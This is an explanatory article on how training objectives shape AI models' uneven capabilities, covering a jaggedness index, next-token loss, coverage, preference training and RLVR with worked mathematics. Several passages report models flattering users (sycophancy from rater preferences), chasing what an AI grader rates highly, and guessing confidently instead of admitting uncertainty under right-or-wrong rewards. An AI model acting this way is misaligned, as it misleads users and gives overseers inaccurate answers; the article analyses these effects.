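# How training objectives shape what AI models can and cannot do

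## What a capability profile is and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a training objective, which is a quantity for the model to improve, such as its accuracy at predicting the next token. A separate program then adjusts the parameters to increase that quantity. The resulting models are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others that look easier. One explanation is that a model becomes good at what its training objective measures and stays weak at what the objective doesn't measure.

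GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model from November 2026, shows the pattern. That month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for an algorithm like theirs, which makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", meaning GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify and then simplify the argument.

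In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers correctly and consistently across variants and repeated runs. The best model did so for 92.4% of the families. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Its failure rate of about one family in thirteen probably exaggerates how often it fails at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from prompts that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. But the failures are real, and they come from the same system as the algorithm.

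### Measuring unevenness

A model's capability profile is its levels of performance across many kinds of task. People have uneven profiles too, so jaggedness refers only to the unevenness that remains when each ability is measured against human performance. A raw test score cannot show this. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 53.6% of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of quick visual judgments such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. That might be a good result on a hard enough exam, but human participants passed 93.1% of this one. Yet researchers developed the ideas behind two theorems in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) in discussions with the same model.

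In January 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a way to put a number on this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, begin by turning each score into a distance from the human average. For task i, let xᵢ be the model's score, μᵢ the human average and σᵢ the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Then

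z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The inner fraction is an ordinary z-score: it gives the number of human standard deviations by which the model stands above or below the average person. The max and min clip it, so that no task can count for more than C in either direction. Morris and colleagues suggest C = 3. Without the clip, a task at which a model is thousands of times better than people would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

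J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J runs from 0 to C and measures how much a model's standing relative to people varies across tasks, regardless of its overall level. A model has an index of 0 if it is exactly one standard deviation below people at every task, or exactly two above them at every task.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two Gemini models and two tests. The mathematics test is the AIME 2025, a selective American contest of fifteen problems. The visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

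| | AIME 2025 | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | Mean | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the puzzle score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores, which is 1.50 here. The later model improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, so the gap narrowed and the index fell to 0.91.

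Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method, which is all Morris and colleagues use them for. The example also shows how much the choice of tests and baselines matters. A perfect AIME score would give a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to pull further ahead in mathematics, and part of the smoothing may come from this limit on scores. The two human averages also come from different groups. AIME participants had to qualify, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts, so a baseline of ordinary adults would put both models further ahead in mathematics and raise both indices.

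There is also no one obvious list of tasks to average over. Morris and colleagues discuss profiles of ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities, profiles of practical skills (one European catalogue lists about 14,000), and profiles of the work people use models for. Each would give the same model a different index. Profiles also change quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had trailed people on the ARC-AGI puzzle series. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the third generation of that series, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

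Morris and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that training may explain the shape of a model's capability profile. They think more or different pretraining data might smooth the profile, while later training towards specific goals might sharpen it.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. Developers train the model on web pages, books, transcripts of online videos and whatever other text they can obtain. At each step the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and the training program changes the parameters to raise that probability. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade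 than he... Here "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. The score does not directly measure truth, so a false sentence in the data counts exactly as much as a true one. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained on instructions or rewards.

In mid-training, developers continue next-token prediction on a narrower, selected body of text to prepare the model for later reinforcement learning. This text is typically rich in mathematics, program code and worked solutions.

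In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, which people write or developers collect from other models. The model again learns by imitation, and the score usually covers only the answer's tokens. During this stage, a model that continues text starts to behave like one that replies to requests.

Preference training replaces example answers with human judgments. Workers see several responses to one prompt and choose the best. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts what raters will prefer. This model then scores new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies use this stage to make models friendly and to stop them from giving dangerous information. Because the score reflects the raters' approval, or a prediction of it, an error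 that raters fail to notice does not lower the score.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains the model on tasks whose results a program can quickly and reliably mark right or wrong, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of software with tests. It needs no example answers or raters. The model tries each task many times, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. The program checks only the result, so any route to it scores the same. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that RLVR had that year become the "de facto new major stage" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Karpathy added that models trained this way discover strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back over them, without being shown how.

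Developers vary this order, and they repeat and blend the stages.

### Success in one attempt and in many

Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.04, so the model has about a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. A model that solved every problem at this rate would score about 5% on pass@1 and about 96% on pass@64.

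Requiring a model to succeed every time has the opposite effect. A model that is right in 98% of attempts gets four in a row right only about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), if its errors are independent. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested were right on 96 to 98% of single attempts. All five scored 100% when one success in four was enough for a family, but they averaged 85.8% when all four had to be right. Much of what looks like a missing ability in the strongest models is therefore an ability they have but don't use every time. Errors are concentrated in visual perception, which accounts for 73% of wrong answers across all the models and where extra reasoning time helps far less than on text.

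The gap between pass@1 and pass@64 also helps explain what RLVR does. If RLVR raises the success rate on the 5% problem to 90%, this may be only amplification, where training makes an existing behaviour more frequent, even though users will see a new skill.

### The claim and its rivals

The best-known version of the training-based explanation is in Karpathy's short essay *The space of minds* (November 2025). It argues that animal intelligence is one small region in a large space of possible minds, and that language models lie elsewhere in that space because different optimisation pressures shaped them. Optimisation pressure is Karpathy's term for the way an objective, applied to particular data or tasks, pushes a system towards some behaviours and away from others. The essay lists the pressures that shaped animals and those that shaped language models.

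| | Pressure | What Karpathy expects it to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Staying alive in a body, in a dangerous physical world | A continuous sense of self; self-preservation |
| Animals | Natural selection | Drives for power, status and reproduction; fear, anger, disgust |
| Animals | Life among others | Heavy investment in reading other minds, bonds and alliances |
| Animals | The balance between exploring and exploiting | Curiosity, play, models of the world |
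| Models | Imitation of human text, which supplies most of the training signal | A "shape shifter" that can imitate any part of its data |
| Models | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems | A habit of guessing what the task is and how to collect its reward |
| Models | Trials on users, in which developers keep the version that people use more | Sycophancy, or playing for the average user's approval |

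Karpathy attributes the jaggedness of models' abilities to training pressures that are narrower than the pressures on animals. An animal faces many tasks at once, some of them posed by rivals and predators, and failing at any one can kill it, which pushes animals towards general competence. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" has no comparable consequence for a model. Karpathy grants that brains and models also differ in their material and in how they learn, but holds that the objective matters most because it determines where a system ends up in the long run.

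The essay reports no experiment, and its examples have other possible explanations. A model receives "strawberry" as one or a few tokens rather than as separate letters, so the miscount may be due as much to the input format as to any lack of pressure. The evidence from GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems, struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is roughly what Karpathy's account predicts, since a proof is easier to check than a user's intention, but it is one commentator's impression. The coffee mugs fit the account less well, because their number is as easy to check as a sum. Machines were also weak at perception long before language models existed. The roboticist Hans Moravec remarked in 1988 that high-level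 reasoning takes relatively little computation and low-level perception takes a great deal.

A rival explanation is that a model's abilities depend mainly on what its training text or tasks contained in quantity, and only secondarily on how it was scored. Consistent with this, Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The scoring was the same for both, but only the earlier problems, or close relatives of them, could have been in the data.

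Another rival explanation is that models have a general ability that grows with scale, that is, with larger models, more data and more computing power. If this is right, the gaps in a profile are mostly tasks for which that ability is not yet strong enough, and the choice among reasonable objectives matters little. The fall in the index from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro fits this explanation, though two tasks are weak evidence. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, takes the opposing view that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental.

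The remaining rival view is that reward training only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. On this view, pretraining determines which abilities a model has, and RLVR changes how often it uses them. Researchers can test this by checking whether the base model, given enough attempts, solves nearly everything that the reward-trained model solves. If the reward-trained model solves problems that its base model fails to solve in any practical number of attempts, that is evidence against the view.

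### Why objective and data are hard to separate

Predicting the next token requires text to predict, and that text determines most of what a model learns. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, and each later token names the tile that moves. A model that learns to predict the next token in these sentences is therefore learning to choose moves. GPT-3 learned English through the same objective, but this model cannot write English because its 17 tokens include no English words.

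The same holds for the full sequence of stages. Pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning all score next-token prediction, so when a model changes between them, the first explanation to consider is the data. Preference training and RLVR change the scoring, but they also introduce new prompts and tasks, so simply comparing a model before and after can't show which change was responsible. In the coffee mug example, one person could blame the objective because training never rewarded counting steaming mugs, and another could blame the data because they never included that task, but both would be describing the same fact, that the task was absent from training.

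Separating the effects of the objective from those of the data requires an experiment that holds one fixed and varies the other, either by scoring the same text in two ways or by applying the same scoring to two bodies of text. This is difficult in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the model trains on its own attempts. A check on each attempt determines whether it is reinforced, so the objective selects the data as training proceeds. The selection is limited to attempts that earlier training stages made likely enough to occur.

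## Theory: what each training objective rewards

A training objective is a formula, so we can calculate which behaviour would score best under it and how much a given improvement would raise the score. For the main objectives, the mathematics is short and the predictions are fairly definite. Next-token prediction should produce a model with well-calibrated probabilities but weak skills in areas that are rare in its training data. Preference training should exaggerate its raters' leanings. RLVR should mostly make a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, and make it say "I don't know" less often.

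### Next-token prediction

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The objective is the average loss per token over all the training text, measured in nats. If a model gives the right token a probability of 50%, the loss at that position is 0.69 nats. The loss is 2.30 nats at 10%, 4.61 at 1%, and zero at 100%.

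Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, and the best strategy is to match the frequencies in the text. Take again the unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he... Suppose that "expected" follows 70% of the time in the training text and "deserved" 30%. A model that gives "expected" a probability of q, and "deserved" the rest, has an average loss of

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

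This comes to 0.69 nats at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, with the minimum at exactly q = 0.7. The 0.61 nats that remain there are the text's entropy, the unpredictability that no model can remove. Any loss above that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's. It is zero only when the two match, so lowering the loss means bringing the model's probabilities closer to the text's.

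A model at the minimum of its loss should also be calibrated, meaning that things it rates 70% likely turn up about 70% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple argument for a weak form of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose scaling up all of the model's higher probabilities by some factor, and shrinking the others to compensate, would lower the loss. Then training has not reached a minimum, because a large model can easily learn such a rescaling. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, reprinted in the paper, fit the prediction. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

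Calibration does not make a model truthful. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model will produce plausible falsehoods, usually known as hallucinations, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their general result compares writing with judging. Let E be the rate at which the model produces errors, and let M be the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements if it had to sort valid ones from errors using its own probabilities. Then

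E ≥ 2M − (number of valid answers / number of possible errors) − miscalibration

For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio in the middle is tiny, and a calibrated model has almost no miscalibration to subtract. If the model can't tell a true birthday from a false one, it will write false ones. How often it does so depends on how many birthdays the training text mentions only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fit the text badly.

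The training objective does not explain every error, as an example in the same paper shows. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model for the task, which involves the same difficulty with tokens as counting letters in "strawberry". R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate one cause, but it suggests that a model can work around the input format by spelling words out.

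Rare skills have a different problem, which is that they count for little in the average loss. Suppose a skill lowers the loss by 2 nats wherever it applies, enough to raise the probability of the right token from 10% to 74%, but applies to only one token in a million. Learning it lowers the average loss by 0.000002 nats. Slightly better guesses about punctuation and common phrases, worth a thousandth of a nat per token on average, would lower it 500 times as much. If a model has limited capacity, the objective favours the better guesses about punctuation and common phrases, even if the rare token is the decisive step in a proof.

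This argument is about which skills training prioritizes, and it doesn't show that rare skills go unlearned. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain ten million tokens of this kind, and each one affects the parameters as much as any other equally surprising token. The arithmetic does show that a developer who watched only the average loss could not tell whether the model had the skill.

### Coverage: what pretraining leaves for later stages

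Later training needs something to work with, and the relevant quantity is coverage, or how much probability a base model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when next-token prediction produces good coverage and why the loss is such an unreliable guide to it. They define a coverage profile. Draw a prompt x and a response y from the training distribution, and compare the probability that the distribution gives to y with the probability that the model gives to it:

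Cov(N) = probability that p_text(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N

The coverage profile is the share of responses to which the model assigns a probability at least N times too low, so a lower number means better coverage. N corresponds roughly to a number of attempts. If a certain answer makes up 10% of the responses in the text and the model produces it 0.1% of the time, the factor is 100, and someone who samples ten responses will probably miss it. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, which draws N responses and keeps the best. On a task with right and wrong answers, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N.

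Two invented models show how loss and coverage can disagree. Each problem has one right answer, which the training text always gives.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 90% on four problems in five, 0.001% on the fifth | 5% on every problem |
| Average loss per answer | 2.39 nats | 3.00 nats |
| pass@1 | 72% | 5% |
| pass@100 | 80% | 99.4% |
| Cov(100) | 20% | 0% |

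Model A has the lower loss and is far better on a single attempt. But model B is the better starting point for any method that can make a hundred attempts and keep the successes, because it solves every problem at least occasionally. The loss averages log ratios, so excellent performance on most problems can offset near-zero probabilities on others. Coverage instead counts the problems on which the ratio is too large for repeated attempts to overcome.

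Length makes the loss still less informative. The loss on a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so small discrepancies accumulate. If a model is off by 0.01 nats per token, its divergence from the text is 1 nat on a 100-token answer and 10 nats on a 1,000-token answer. In the simplest guarantee that Chen and colleagues derive from the loss, about exp(divergence / permitted error) attempts are enough. For a permitted error of 10%, that is about 22,000 attempts for the short answer and about 10⁴³ for the long one. Nothing this bad happened in their experiments, where small models learned to find paths through graphs. The divergence grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile did not.

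Rare events can make the loss infinite while coverage stays good. Suppose an event happens once in a thousand times and a model is trained on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the event. If none does, the best-fitting model gives the event a probability of zero, and its expected loss is infinite because the event will eventually occur, even though the model covers the other 999 cases in a thousand.

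The coverage principle is the claim that next-token prediction improves coverage even though coverage is not its objective, and that this takes less data than reaching a low loss on whole responses. If a model gives a training response a probability at least N times lower than the true distribution does, its log-likelihood on that response is lower by at least log N. A model that did this often would fit the data worse than another available model, so it could not be the best-fitting one. Chen and colleagues use this argument to derive a bound on Cov(N) that shrinks as the data grow and does not depend directly on response length. In the graph experiments, the divergence fell steadily throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the divergence did.

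The theorem assumes that the training text contains successes at the task, since matching text without them doesn't help. It also assumes that later training draws its prompts from the same distribution as pretraining. Good coverage is enough for best-of-N to succeed, but Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown. Researchers can't measure a real language model's coverage profile directly because they don't know the true probabilities of the text, so they use pass@k at large k instead.

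*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested the idea on a real model. It changed supervised fine-tuning so that each step skips the examples on which the model has already improved most. This keeps training from adding more probability to answers the model can readily produce. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 scored 51.4% on pass@1 with this change and 53.0% without it. On pass@16, it scored 78.8% with the change and 74.7% without it. When the researchers then applied reinforcement learning to both versions, the one with better coverage finished up to 3.9 percentage points ahead on pass@1. The experiment shows that training that lowers a model's score at one stage can prepare it better for the next, although pass@16 did not improve on one set of 500 mathematics problems.

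### Preference training

Preference training needs to turn choices into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

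If raters pick a flattering answer over a blunt one 73% of the time, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, whether or not it is accurate. The score gap is also the same when all raters lean mildly towards an answer as when 73% strongly prefer it and the rest strongly dislike it.

Training then raises the expected reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out the standard form. Writing π₀ for the old model's probabilities and π for the new one's, the quantity to maximise is

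average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. π* maximises the objective because the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where the first term does not depend on π and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

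The new probability is the old probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and β is 0.2. Since exp(1 / 0.2) is about 148, the odds of a correct answer rise by that factor, whatever they were before.

| Chance of a correct answer before training | Best policy at β = 0.2 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 99.96% |
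| 1% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

At β = 0.2, an answer that appeared once in a hundred attempts becomes the usual answer, while one that appeared once in a million remains too rare for users to notice. The training amplifies answers the model already gave. The right-hand column shows that halving β raises an answer that started at 0.01% from 1.5% to 69%. With no penalty, the best policy is correct every time from any starting point above zero. The limit comes from the penalty, which a developer can loosen, so the formula does not prove that reward training can never get far beyond the base model.

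The same formula has two other consequences. First, answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio. If a model used to give one acceptable proof nine times as often as another, and raters like both equally, it will continue to do so, and its style of proof will still come from pretraining. Second, small preferences can become large ones. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two answers only 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. If the old model gave the two equally often, the optimal model gives the flattering one 73% of the time at β = 0.2 and 98% of the time at β = 0.05. Sycophancy, which experiments have measured directly, could therefore come from raters who only slightly prefer flattery.

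*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the formula for r, which expresses the reward in terms of the old and new probabilities. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the unknown Z cancels out. Developers can then train the model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Under the theory's assumptions, the optimum is the same as with reinforcement learning, so the predictions about amplification also apply here.

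### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In RLVR the reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, for example 16, and a program marks each. GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

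The update makes tokens more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from attempts with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can shift a token's probability, and many versions add a KL penalty like the one in preference training.

If 2 of the 16 attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If only one passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so when an attempt ends correctly, training reinforces its faulty steps as much as its sound ones.

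When all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Learning from a hard problem therefore depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ for a success rate of p. That chance is 81% at a success rate of 10%, 15% at 1%, and 1.6% at 0.1%. A problem at 10% usually gives a useful signal and soon becomes easier, while a problem at 0.1% rarely gives any. To give the harder problem the same 81% chance, the developer would need groups of about 1,700 attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found, as this predicts, that training with right-or-wrong rewards did not succeed on behaviour to which the base model gave almost no probability.

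*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO settles at a higher success rate than that of the model it started from. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate that if the base model solves a problem with probability α, the number of checks needed to make success reliable grows in proportion to 1/α. Lowering α from 1% to 0.0001% therefore multiplies the number of checks by ten thousand.

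If the base model does no better than chance, the number of tries needed to find the correct answer grows exponentially with the answer's length. An answer of 20 steps with 10 options at each has 10²⁰ possibilities, and a reward based only on the final result doesn't show which steps were right. If the reward instead scores each step as the model makes it, the model can try the options for one step at a time, which takes at most about 200 tries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a result of this form for step-by-step rewards.

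Their proofs assume a simplified model with fixed internal features and exactly one acceptable response to each prompt, and the exponential scaling is a worst case. Real problems often have many acceptable solutions. A real model also shares its parameters across problems, so practice on easy problems may raise its chance of solving harder ones before it has solved any of them. Malladi and colleagues explicitly allow for this when they discuss groups in which every attempt fails.

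The theory therefore supports a weaker version of the view that reward training only brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining. An ability is easy to strengthen if the base model shows it occasionally, and becomes harder to strengthen the more rarely it appears. There is no fixed point at which an ability becomes too rare to strengthen, because the difficulty also depends on the number of attempts, the detail of the reward and the choice of easier problems to practise on.

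### Why right-or-wrong marking favours guessing

Marking answers 1 or 0 also rewards guessing on questions the model cannot answer reliably. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as an error. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for expressing uncertainty, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

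RLVR uses the same kind of marks as its reward, and the GRPO formula shows how this encourages guessing. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question, answering "I don't know" in 8 and guessing in the other 8, and one guess is right. The correct guess gets an advantage of +3.87. The other 15 attempts, including all the honest ones, get −0.26. The guesses have a higher average advantage than the "I don't know" answers, so the model will guess more often next time.

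The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for errors, tied to a threshold t that the instructions state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and answering pays if the model is more than 50% sure. At t = 0.9 an error costs 9 points, and it pays only above 90%. Ordinary marking is the special case t = 0. They want the threshold stated because no single way of behaving is best under every possible penalty, but a model that knows the threshold can adapt to it.

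With the 9-point penalty, each "I don't know" in the same group of 16 attempts gets an advantage of +0.86, and the guesses average −0.86. The penalty also helps when no attempt is correct. If 8 attempts are "I don't know" and 8 are wrong answers, ordinary marking scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing. With the penalty, the wrong answers score lower, and the model learns to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a related change to RLVR, rewarding "I don't know", reduced wrong answers.

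The pressure to guess depends on how likely a guess is to be right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses will include a correct one 99% of the time, so training will almost always reinforce guessing. For an unknown birthday, the figure is about 4%. For a long proof, it is practically zero. Guessing is still the optimal policy in theory, but training will almost never produce the lucky success that would reinforce it. Bluffing should therefore be most common where answers are short and there are few options.

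### From the best policy to a trained model

That gap between what is optimal and what training reinforces is general. Most of the results above describe the best possible policy, or the speed of learning in a simplified model. Real training starts from particular parameters, moves in small steps and stops when the developer decides.

Training can make a model less likely to give the best answers while its average reward rises. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. When they apply REINFORCE, the basic method from which GRPO descends, the average reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. The result holds even when the method uses exact averages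 instead of samples, so it is not caused by bad luck in sampling.

Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 10% of the time, a decent answer (reward 0.9) 80% of the time and a bad one (reward 0) 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.82. REINFORCE adjusts each answer's internal score in proportion to its probability times its margin over that average, which is 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018 for the excellent answer and 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.064 for the decent one. The decent answer has a smaller margin, but it comes up so much more often that its score rises more than three times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the excellent answer becomes rarer, which makes its next adjustment smaller.

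This example depends on partial credit. If the only rewards are 1 and 0, the average reward on a single problem equals the chance of a correct answer, so one cannot rise while the other falls. The theorem therefore matters more directly for preference training, which uses graded scores, than for plain RLVR. Even in RLVR, though, the average reward over many problems can rise while the model stops solving some of them.

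A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the best answer has become very rare. According to Huang and colleagues, it helps to measure the penalty from a recent version of the model that is updated throughout training. With the same reward, training with the fixed base model as the reference can stall for an exponentially long time, while training with the updated reference keeps improving. The training method also matters in pretraining. Chen and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent can produce a model with worse coverage on long responses than the best-fitting model, and that rescaling each step removes the problem.

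*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence that the same reward training leads to different outcomes depending on what pretraining made available. The penalised optimum would predict this, since its formula includes the old probabilities.

Generalisation is harder to predict from any of these formulas. An objective scores a model only on the prompts in its training set, and many different models can earn the same score there. For example, a model that had memorised the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers would do as well on two-digit addition as one that had learned to carry digits, but only the second could add three-digit numbers. The penalised optimum treats each prompt separately, as if the developer could set the answer probabilities for one without affecting any other, but in a real model the prompts share parameters. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the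 effect of a training prompt on another problem depends on how much the two overlap in the model's internal features and on which strategies the model preferred before training. The same mixture of training problems can therefore make a strategy more common in one case and less common in another.

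## Predicting errors from next-word prediction and testing finished models

One way to test whether an objective shapes a commercial model is to use the objective to predict where the model should fail, and then test it there. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for next-word prediction, which researchers also call autoregression, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They borrowed the approach from cognitive science, which often explains a mind by the problem it developed to solve. In their analogy, people get back pain because they walk on two legs with a spine that evolved in animals that walked on four. A model that learned to predict web text might have similar trouble when people use it for something else.

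In this analysis, the problem a model has to solve consists of its training task, the distribution of its training text and its architecture. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the method as a computational-level analysis, which starts from the problem and leaves aside the model's internal workings.

### Why probability can matter when there is one right answer

McCoy and colleagues develop their predictions using the shift cipher, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and wraps round from z to a. With a shift of 13, or rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers the message. Each coded message has only one right answer, so how common that answer is in ordinary text should make no difference.

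For a language model it can make a difference. The model looks for the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The second is how probable the candidate is as text, regardless of the message. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor would not affect its choice. A model's estimates of fit are never that precise, so several candidates remain possible and the second factor can determine which one the model chooses.

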